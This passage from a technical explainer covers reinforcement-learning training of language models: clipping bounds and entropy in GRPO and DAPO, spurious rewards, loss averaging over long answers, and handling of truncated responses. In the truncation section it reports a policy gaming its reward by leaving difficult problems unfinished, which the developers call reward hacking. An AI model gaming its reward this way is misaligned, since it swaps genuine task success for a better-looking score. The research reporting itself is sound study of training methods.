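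Clipping also does nothing on the first of DAPO's 16 updates per round, when every ratio is still 1, and it affects few tokens on the others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the share is usually below 1% in GRPO training. The clipped tokens tend to be those with low probabilities, because their ratios can change more. A token with a probability of 0.01 can double it with an increase of only one percentage point, while a token at 0.9 can never reach a ratio above 1.11.

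### Negative advantages and high ratios

When the advantage is positive, a token's push has a weight of at most $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}$. When it is negative, the weight is $\rho|\hat{A}|$, and $\rho$ has no practical upper limit. For example, a token in a wrong answer whose probability has risen fivefold gets five times the usual downward push.

PPO has the same gap, but Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* that it does more damage in GRPO. An accurate value model would rarely give a useful token a large negative advantage, but GRPO gives one to every token in a wrong answer, including those in correct steps. In their GRPO run, the ratio averaged 1.0002 and exceeded 1.2 for only 0.2% of tokens, but its maximum was about 40.

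An older remedy is dual clipping, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training agents to play a multiplayer video game. For negative advantages, it stops the objective from falling below $c\hat{A}$, where $c$ is a constant such as 3. Liu and Chen's method, ABC-GRPO, drops the minimum altogether and maximizes

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}.$$

For a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the objective is −5 under GRPO, −3 under dual clipping and −1.2 under ABC-GRPO.

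These are values of the objective, not of its gradient. Once the value reaches a cap, it stops changing with the weights, so the gradient is zero. Dual clipping with $c=3$ therefore gives no gradient to a token in a wrong answer once its probability has more than tripled. ABC-GRPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ gives no gradient to any token whose ratio is outside 0.8 to 1.2. The drawback of this protection is that the objective no longer corrects tokens whose probabilities have moved far in the wrong direction.

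Liu and Chen trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO's problem set, sampling eight responses per problem and changing only the clipping rule between runs. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

| Clipping rule | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Entropy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 61.1% | – |
| GRPO, both bounds 0.2 | 34.5% | 59.4% | 0.036 |
| Dual clipping, $c=3$ | 34.5% | 61.7% | 0.032 |
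| DAPO's bounds, 0.2 and 0.28 | 36.5% | 69.5% | – |
| GRPO with a cap of 1.2 for negative advantages | 37.7% | 67.2% | – |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3% | 70.3% | 0.39 |

Most of ABC-GRPO's gain came from the cap for negative advantages. ABC-GRPO's lead over DAPO's bounds in mean@64 was not statistically significant, and the comparison used one training run per method.

Liu and Chen's results don't fit well with their explanation that a few tokens with extreme ratios cause GRPO's entropy collapse. Dual clipping removes the gradient from every token with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3, yet entropy collapsed just as it did in GRPO. When they loosened ABC-GRPO's cap from 1.2 to 1.3, entropy fell to 0.045. So if the cap's benefit is real, it comes mainly from the more numerous tokens with ratios just above 1.2. They ran each setting only once, so chance could also explain part of the apparent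 benefit.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) proposes a different change to clipping and treats negative advantages the opposite way. Like GRPO, it leaves their weight uncapped at high ratios, and the paper attributes part of the method's stability to this. In its experiments, a method that caps the weight in every case lost accuracy sharply late in training. Both studies also changed other parts of the objective, so their results don't settle whether a cap helps.

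### DAPO's argument for a higher upper bound

DAPO reports that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Such responses are more likely to all get the same reward, which makes their advantages zero. The paper attributes the fall in entropy to the upper clip bound.

The upper bound is relative to a token's probability at sampling time. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 0.01 stops getting an upward push at 0.012. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops training from pushing it towards 1. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain, while unlikely ones gain little from a round even if they led to a correct answer. *DAPO* reports that the tokens that reached the upper bound during training had an average probability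 below 0.2.

DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper bound to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

| Probability at sampling | Upward push stops at ($\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$) | Upward push stops at ($\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | Never | Never |

The difference within one round is tiny, but it compounds because each new batch resets the ratio to 1. If a token's probability started at 0.01 and rose exactly to the bound in each of ten successive rounds, it would end at 0.062 with the lower setting and 0.118 with the higher one.

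DAPO does not loosen the lower bound because that would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero, and the policy would soon stop sampling them. With the higher upper bound, entropy stayed higher and the responses were more varied. In DAPO's breakdown of its techniques, the AIME 2024 score rose by two percentage points when Clip-Higher was added.

This argument explains why the probabilities of rare tokens in correct answers grow slowly. It does not by itself explain why entropy falls, because the lower bound also limits how much probability rare tokens in wrong answers lose. Whether equal bounds reduce entropy overall depends on which effect is larger.

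### Which updates raise entropy

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\pi_v$ its probability, the entropy $H$ at that position changes with the logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H).$$

The rate is positive when $\pi_v$ is below $e^{-H}$ and negative when it is above. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.39, and $e^{-H}$ is 0.67. Increasing the logit of the most likely token lowers entropy, while increasing the logit of either rare token raises it.

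Combined with the sign of the advantage, this gives four kinds of update. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, describe them as follows:

| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer (probability pushed up) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer (probability pushed down) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens are likely, so the effects in the left-hand column usually dominate. In line with this, Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

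Clipping mainly affects the right-hand column, because rare tokens reach the bounds most easily. The upper clip lowers entropy because it removes some updates that make rare tokens in correct answers more likely. The lower clip raises entropy because it removes some updates that make rare tokens in wrong answers less likely. When Hao and colleagues varied the bounds, raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ slowed or reversed entropy collapse, and raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ made it worse.

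The full formula estimates the entropy change at each position from the advantage, the token's probability, the current entropy and the clipping rule. In three GRPO runs, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual changes, while those of an earlier, simpler formula had almost none. So the four kinds of update indicate the usual direction of the entropy change but leave much of the change at individual positions unexplained. One likely reason is that the formula treats the logits at different positions as independent, although they depend on the same weights.

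### Separating the two clips

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the effect of each bound. They show that for a small step, the change in entropy at one position is the sum of three parts:

- the change that the rewards would cause without any clipping
- a contribution from the lower clip, which grows with the chance that a token has fallen below the lower bound and with the size of its negative advantage
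- a contribution from the upper clip, which enters with a minus sign and grows with the chance that a token has risen above the upper bound and with the size of its positive advantage

In the simpler of the two versions, each clip's contribution also includes the factor $-\log\pi_v - H$, which measures how much more surprising the clipped token is than an average token at that position. If the clipped tokens are rarer than average, this factor is positive, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip reduces it.

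To prove that this is the usual case, Park and colleagues assume that one token at each position holds nearly all the probability. The assumption often holds. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions in answers to grade-school problems, and at least 99% at 63% of positions. After 360 steps of training, those shares of positions had risen to 92% and 86%.

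The proof needs the stricter figure. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's, the top token must have a probability of roughly 98.7%. The proof also covers only a single step from one sampled token. Positions with such a high top probability usually contribute little to average entropy, so the proof is least informative about the positions that contribute most. Support for the general claim therefore comes from the experiments.

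In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model was given random weights, which made its next-token probabilities nearly uniform, and was trained with random rewards. Entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over the whole run, even with both clipping bounds tightened to 0.02. Clipping has a consistent effect on entropy only if the model has already learned to prefer some tokens strongly.

The most direct test uses Qwen2.5-3B, real GRPO advantages and the AdamW optimizer. Park and colleagues made one ordinary update, then copied the entire state of the training run, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the order of the data. From this state they made the second update in four ways, with no clipping, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, and both. They measured the entropy of the four resulting policies on the same text. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and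 batch, containing about 397,000 response tokens in total.

| | Effect of the lower clip on entropy | Effect of the upper clip on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Other clip off | +0.00054 | −0.00157 |
| Other clip on | +0.00064 | −0.00148 |

The four policies differ only in clipping, so clipping causes any difference between them after a single update. The upper clip has two to three times the effect on entropy of the lower one. With both active, clipping lowers entropy by about 0.0009 per update, which adds up over hundreds of updates.

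Part of the imbalance may come from the bounds themselves. A token's probability reaches the upper bound after rising by 20%, but a probability that has fallen to 0.8 of its former value would have to rise by 25% to recover. In proportional terms, a lower bound of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an upper bound of 1.25. By this measure, DAPO's range of 0.8 to 1.28 is closer to symmetric than the earlier range of 0.8 to 1.2.

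### What the bounds do to accuracy

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's problem set with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. They ran each setting three times and averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks. The ranges are standard deviations across runs.

| Setting | Pass@32 | Mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7% | 38.0 ± 1.0% |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6% | 38.2 ± 3.1% |
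| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7% | 35.6 ± 1.8% |

Removing the upper clip raised pass@32 by five points and left mean@32 almost unchanged. The gain is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs.

Removing either clip also made results vary more between runs. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation of pass@32 was 1.2 points with both clips. It was 11.3 without the upper clip and 14.4 without the lower one, so at least one run in each case did much worse than the others. Raising the upper bound moderately, as DAPO does, is more cautious than removing the upper clip.

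A second set of runs tried 15 combinations of bounds on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.3 and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 0.1 to 0.3. Runs with higher entropy also had higher pass@32 on grade-school problems, but entropy had no clear relationship with mean@32. Lowering $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ raised entropy just as raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ did, so trainers can also adjust entropy with the lower bound, which DAPO left unchanged. However, entropy rose out of control at $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, whatever the upper bound, though not at 0.15.

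Clipping is only one cause of entropy collapse. With only the lower clip on, entropy rose when the rewards were random but still fell when they were real. Learning which answers are correct concentrates the policy on fewer answers, and changing the bounds only slows or speeds up that process. Park and colleagues found the same opposite effects with a small KL penalty and with Llama models.

### When entropy is too high

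High entropy is useful only if the extra variety includes good answers. *CE-GPPO* compared several ways of preventing entropy collapse in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. In plain GRPO, entropy settled at about 0.06. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 slowed the fall, but entropy still reached the same level and test scores dropped. Tripling the coefficient to 0.003 made entropy explode and scores get much worse, so the bonus is hard to tune.

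In the same comparison, GRPO with DAPO's unequal bounds (Clip-Higher) scored 59.7% on AIME 2024, against 55.3% with equal bounds. But entropy started to climb again around step 300, which *CE-GPPO* interprets as a sign of too much exploration.

The method it proposes restores part of the gradient from clipped tokens. A token above the upper bound in a correct answer gets a gradient weight of $\beta_2(1+\varepsilon)$, and a token below the lower bound in a wrong answer gets $\beta_1(1-\varepsilon)$. Setting both coefficients to zero restores ordinary clipping. A larger $\beta_2$ keeps entropy up and a larger $\beta_1$ lowers it, as the analysis of rare tokens predicts.

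The 7-billion-weight model did best with $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. Entropy stayed fairly steady, and the model scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, entropy rose early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. Changing $\beta_1$ to 0.5 partway through such a run lowered entropy and improved the results. A smaller model with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$ lost entropy quickly, and its accuracy then dropped. These runs suggest keeping entropy high early in training and letting it decline gradually later, but they don't establish a target value, since models start with different levels of entropy.

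### Random rewards

Random rewards are a hard case for any explanation of clipping. If a coin flip decides whether a response gets a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages are independent of the responses and average out to zero. The expected policy gradient is then also zero, so any systematic improvement must come from something else.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a large improvement after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Rewarding answers by coin flip raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points from a baseline of 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the coin-flip and wrong-answer rewards or got worse.

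The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favors behavior that was already likely before training, even when the rewards carry no information. The upper bound lets a token gain at most $\varepsilon$ times its old probability, so a common token can gain much more in absolute terms than a rare one. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason by writing Python code, which it can't run. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Before training, these answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers.

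The change in style can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, increasing the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 58%. Switching entirely to code would have raised it to 60.9%, but the trained model reached about 71%.

Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation using the same model, training data and main settings. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. When they switched it off, accuracy often still improved, and in some runs with clipping, accuracy declined. They conclude that clipping did not produce the gains.

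They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because with random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages out, whereas a small correction that is always in the same direction can build up.

Clipping did have a consistent effect on entropy, which fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without. Park and colleagues likewise found that random rewards with equal bounds reduced entropy in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They suggest that falling entropy, which makes a model stick to its preferred answers, may be the main effect of training on random rewards. But falling entropy can't explain the gains in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, where entropy rose.

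Those runs also show why clipping is useful. Without it, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning data improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They measure how much advantage correct responses lose when a coin flip replaces the checker. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ correct, the average loss is $k(G-k)/G$, which shrinks as $k$ approaches $G$. But this loss equals the total advantage that a working checker would have given the correct responses, so random rewards give them no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why stronger models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

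Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Spurious Rewards*, substitutes for real rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

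Chen and colleagues reply that the stronger Llama model gained from random rewards, while a small Qwen2.5-Math model did not gain as much despite possible contamination. This suggests that familiarity with the test is not enough to produce a gain. Familiarity may still have contributed, since they also report contamination in the original Llama model and in the teacher model used to train it to reason.

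The measured gain also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards* notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, because adding those examples requires no training. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore have been achievable with a better prompt alone.

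*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. This is also a reason for caution about the accuracy results for clipping, because Liu and Chen, *CE-GPPO* and Park and colleagues' main comparison all used Qwen models or models derived from them. The evidence on entropy is broader, since the two clips' opposite effects also appeared in Llama.

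## Weighting long and truncated answers

Clipping determines whether a token contributes to an update. The size of its contribution also depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens, because answers in one group can differ in length by a factor of ten or more. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO each average differently. Answers cut off at the length limit raise a related problem, because they have no final result to check.

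### Three ways to average the loss

Write $S_i$ for the sum of the clipped terms of all the tokens in response $i$. (The loss that software minimizes is the objective with its sign reversed.) GRPO averages within each response before averaging over the group, DAPO averages over all the group's tokens at once, and Dr. GRPO divides the total by a constant that includes a fixed number $M$, such as the maximum response length:

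$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{GM}.$$

Suppose a group of four answers contains two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two correct ones, of 450 tokens each, with $M = 2{,}000$.

| Averaging rule | Weight of each token in the 100-token answer | Weight of each token in the 1,000-token answer | Share of the group's weight on the 1,000-token answer |
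|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/400 | 1/4,000 | 25% |
| DAPO | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 50% |

GRPO gives both wrong answers the same total weight, so it penalizes each token of the longer one only a tenth as much.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO give the same relative weights within a group, but DAPO gives every prompt the same total weight, while Dr. GRPO gives more to prompts with long answers. Some projects, such as the one described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, average over all tokens in the batch instead of the group, which also favors prompts with long answers.

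### Length bias and the growth of answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to check and revise its reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth may come from GRPO's division by answer length.

On the first update after sampling, and without a KL penalty, GRPO's gradient for one prompt is

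$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Dividing by length therefore has the same effect as replacing each advantage with $\hat{A}_i/T_i$. In the example, the advantage of a wrong answer is −1, which becomes −0.01 for the 100-token answer and −0.001 for the 1,000-token one. Training then favors long wrong answers over short ones and, for the same reason, short correct answers over long ones.

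Which tendency is stronger depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model towards listing too few objects. The project switched to dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does.

The bias is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that developers carried this over from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the division is harmless.

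To test their explanation, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow uncontrollably. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. The difference in length was similar for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

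These runs suggest that some of GRPO's growth in length is wasted, although dropping the standard deviation may also have contributed to the difference. They don't show how much of the growth is useful. Answers also grew longer under Dr. GRPO, and the bias can't explain that growth.

Figures for R1-Zero also point to other causes. Liu and colleagues compared it with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold each. The bias alone should have made correct answers shorter. But the comparison is imperfect, because training changes which questions the model gets right. If it now solves harder questions, its correct answers will be longer on average. Liu and colleagues point out that harder questions may also explain why wrong answers are longer than correct ones.

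Longer answers are not always better reasoned. For nearly half of the questions where R1-Zero sometimes rechecked its work, the answers with rechecking were no more accurate than those without. But some extra length helps, at least when training is long enough. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy.

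### Why DAPO averages over tokens

*DAPO* arrives at nearly the same weighting as Dr. GRPO for a different reason. Its training run was meant to produce long reasoning, and the paper argues that averaging per response gives each token in a long answer too little weight. The policy is then slow to learn the reasoning patterns in good long answers, and it gets little punishment for the gibberish or repeated words that bad ones often contain. In DAPO's comparison, averaging per response led to an unhealthy rise in both entropy and length. Averaging over tokens added little to accuracy but made length grow more steadily.

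Token-level averaging restrained answer length in Liu and colleagues' small model and helped DAPO's large one learn from long answers. These results are compatible because the averaging strengthens both the reward for long correct answers and the penalty for long wrong ones.

### When long answers dominate the gradient

Giving every token equal weight means that the longest answers have the most influence on the update. One objection is that they are also the noisiest. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the variance of an answer's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. If the expected gradient is the same at every length, the noise relative to the signal is proportional to

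$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}} \ \text{ for GRPO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}}{G} \ \text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO.}$$

The second is never smaller than the first. In the group of four above, the values are 8.0 and 11.2, so averaging over tokens makes the update about 39% noisier.

Their method, VL Norm, weights each answer by $1/T_i^{\alpha}$ and rescales the weights to a constant sum. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Dr. GRPO's average, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the least noise. Their claim that the method is unbiased for every $\alpha$ depends on the same assumption, that an answer's length is unrelated to its gradient. Liu and colleagues object that length and correctness are related. At $\alpha = 1$, the relative weights within a group are the same as GRPO's, so VL Norm also favors long wrong answers over short wrong ones.

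He and colleagues compared the rules and kept everything else fixed, including the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given result. The table shows mean@8 at the best checkpoint, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens.

| Task and model size | GRPO's average | DAPO's average | Dr. GRPO's average | VL Norm, $\alpha = 1$ |
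|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3 billion | 81.1% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| CountDown, 7 billion | 82.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 59.0% |

On CountDown, GRPO's average beat the other two standard rules at both sizes. Runs that gave every token equal weight often had entropy spikes, which tended to coincide with sudden drops in accuracy. Models often ran past the length limit on this task, and equal weight per token gives those long answers a large share of the update. If seven answers have 1,000 tokens each and an eighth runs to 3,072, the eighth gets 31% of the weight instead of 12.5%. On mathematics, the three standard rules were within a point of each other and entropy hardly differed.

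A second objection concerns the balance between correct and wrong answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, DAPO's average is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{\sum_i T_i}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right),$$

where $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, and $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are their average clipped terms per token with the advantage factored out. In the example, the average lengths are 450 and 550 tokens, so the wrong answers get 22% more weight in total than the correct ones. Under GRPO, the two sides balance.

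This imbalance is consistent with the plain policy gradient, which sums the contributions of all tokens and so gives long answers more terms. Huang and colleagues show that DAPO's loss drifts well above zero during training while GRPO's stays close to zero. This difference follows from the answer lengths alone and doesn't establish that the imbalance is harmful.

Accuracy is better evidence. Their own rule averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with DAPO's clip bounds and groups of 16. Each table cell gives the highest mean@8 during training and then the final one, both averaged over six benchmarks.

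| Model and training problems | GRPO's average | DAPO's average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO's problems | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO's problems | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

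The peaks are close together, but with averaging over tokens, scores fell the most from their peak by the end of training in all four settings. Huang and colleagues attribute the results to two properties of answer length. A wide spread of lengths favors averaging over tokens, because per-response averaging then underweights long answers the most, while a large gap in length between correct and wrong answers favors averaging per response. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the wider spread and Qwen3-1.7B the larger gap. The explanation fits most of the table, but with only two models it remains a hypothesis.

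The choice seems to matter less at larger scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared GRPO's average, DAPO's average and an average over all tokens in the batch on a model with 8 billion weights. DAPO's average had the highest projected final accuracy, and the team adopted it. The team later changed one part of its finished recipe at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU hours. Most variants ended at similar accuracy and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it.

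### Answers cut off at the length limit

Training software cuts off any response that reaches a maximum number of tokens. A truncated response has no final answer, so by default it gets the same reward as a wrong one. This penalty adds noise because it ignores the quality of the reasoning. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, a sound solution that needs 20,500 tokens counts as a failure, while a nearly identical one that ends at 20,400 counts as a success. The policy gets contradictory signals about the reasoning the two solutions share.

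The penalty also gives the policy a second way to raise its reward. As the Skywork report shows, the expected reward for a prompt is a product:

$$p = P(\text{response finishes}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{response finishes}).$$

If 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct, the expected reward is 0.30. If 90% finish and 40% of those are correct, the expected reward rises to 0.36, even though a smaller share of the finished answers is correct. Something similar happened when Skywork's developers trained a 7-billion-weight model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. About 40% of its responses were truncated at the start. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and began to recover only afterwards.

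DAPO's first remedy is overlong filtering, which masks truncated responses so that their tokens contribute nothing to the loss. *DAPO* reports that this made training much more stable and improved accuracy.

Its second remedy, the soft overlong punishment, adds a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. For a response of $T$ tokens, a limit $L_{\max}$ and a margin $L_{\text{cache}}$, the penalty is

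$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}, \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - T}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < T \le L_{\max}, \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } T > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

DAPO uses a limit of 20,480 tokens and a margin of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the margin, it is

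$$\frac{16{,}384 - 18{,}432}{4{,}096} = -0.5.$$

With DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1, a correct answer of this length gets 0.5 in total and a wrong one gets −1.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, while a wrong answer of any length gets at most −1. The penalty therefore favors shorter answers, but a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

### Tests of filtering and length penalties

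Masking truncated responses removes an unfair penalty, but it also removes the model's incentive to finish. Skywork's developers compared two kinds of masking with no masking, again with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. One kind still counts truncated responses towards the group's mean and standard deviation, while the other leaves them out. In a group with two correct, three wrong and three truncated responses, counting the truncated ones gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Leaving them out changes these values to +1.22 and −0.82.

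When truncated responses did not count, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses also rose and overall training accuracy fell. The policy could improve its score by leaving difficult problems unfinished, which the developers describe as a form of reward hacking. The other version's results fell between those of this version and no masking. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three policies were equally accurate on AIME 2024, and the one trained without masking used the fewest tokens. Its answer length and accuracy both rose again in the next stage of training, so the shorter answers did no lasting harm. The developers therefore left truncated responses unmasked.

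*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from NVIDIA, tested filtering at four successive length limits while training another 7-billion-weight model on mathematics. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and hurt at 32,000. The final model trained without filtering scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, compared with 70.2% and 45.1% for the one trained with filtering. The model trained without filtering remained ahead when both could write up to 64,000 tokens.

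According to the paper, a flat penalty adds less noise when fewer responses are truncated, while the pressure to be concise remains useful. This fits the trend over the four stages but doesn't explain why filtering helped at 8,000 tokens here and not in Skywork's test, where truncation was at least as common. The two projects started from different models, and the benefit of filtering may depend on how many truncated answers would have reached a correct result if allowed to finish.

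He and colleagues tested both of DAPO's remedies on CountDown with the 3-billion-weight model, and neither helped. Filtering produced the longest responses and the soft penalty the shortest. They believe the short responses limited exploration. Their margin was 2,048 tokens, so with a 3,072-token limit the penalty would start at 1,024 tokens. That is a third of the way to the limit, compared with four fifths in DAPO's own setting. The result is weak evidence against a penalty with a narrower margin.

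*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masks a truncated response only under certain conditions, including that the response isn't already incorrect and doesn't repeat itself. This spares promising responses that ran out of room but still penalizes endless repetition. Masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then decline. Selective masking was more stable than masking all or none of them, and reached higher final performance.

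Another option is to prevent truncation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* lets the model reason for up to 12,288 tokens, then inserts a message that time is up, which prompts the model to write its solution within another 2,048 tokens. The checker can then grade answers that would otherwise have been cut off. Even so, the project's baseline run became unstable after about 3,500 GPU hours, when more than 10% of responses were truncated.

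## Old samples, mismatched software and training collapse

The probability ratio can correct for old data only while the policy that generated a response stays close to the policy being trained on it. When the two move too far apart, training can collapse, with an abrupt and severe fall in reward. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that collapse was often irreversible, even after going back to an earlier checkpoint and carefully adjusting the clip bounds.

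### Three sources of mismatch

The first source is making several updates from one batch. The data's staleness is the number of updates made since the policy generated the responses. In DAPO's recipe, each round has 16 updates, so staleness reaches 15 at the last one.

Asynchronous generation also makes the data staler. To avoid waiting for the slowest responses, an asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time on separate GPUs, and sends new weights to the generating GPUs only every few updates. One response can contain text from several policies. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes a system that pauses unfinished responses when the batch reaches its token budget and continues them with the updated policy. The system discards responses that stay unfinished for too many rounds.

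The third source is the software. Developers usually generate responses with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a different one, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

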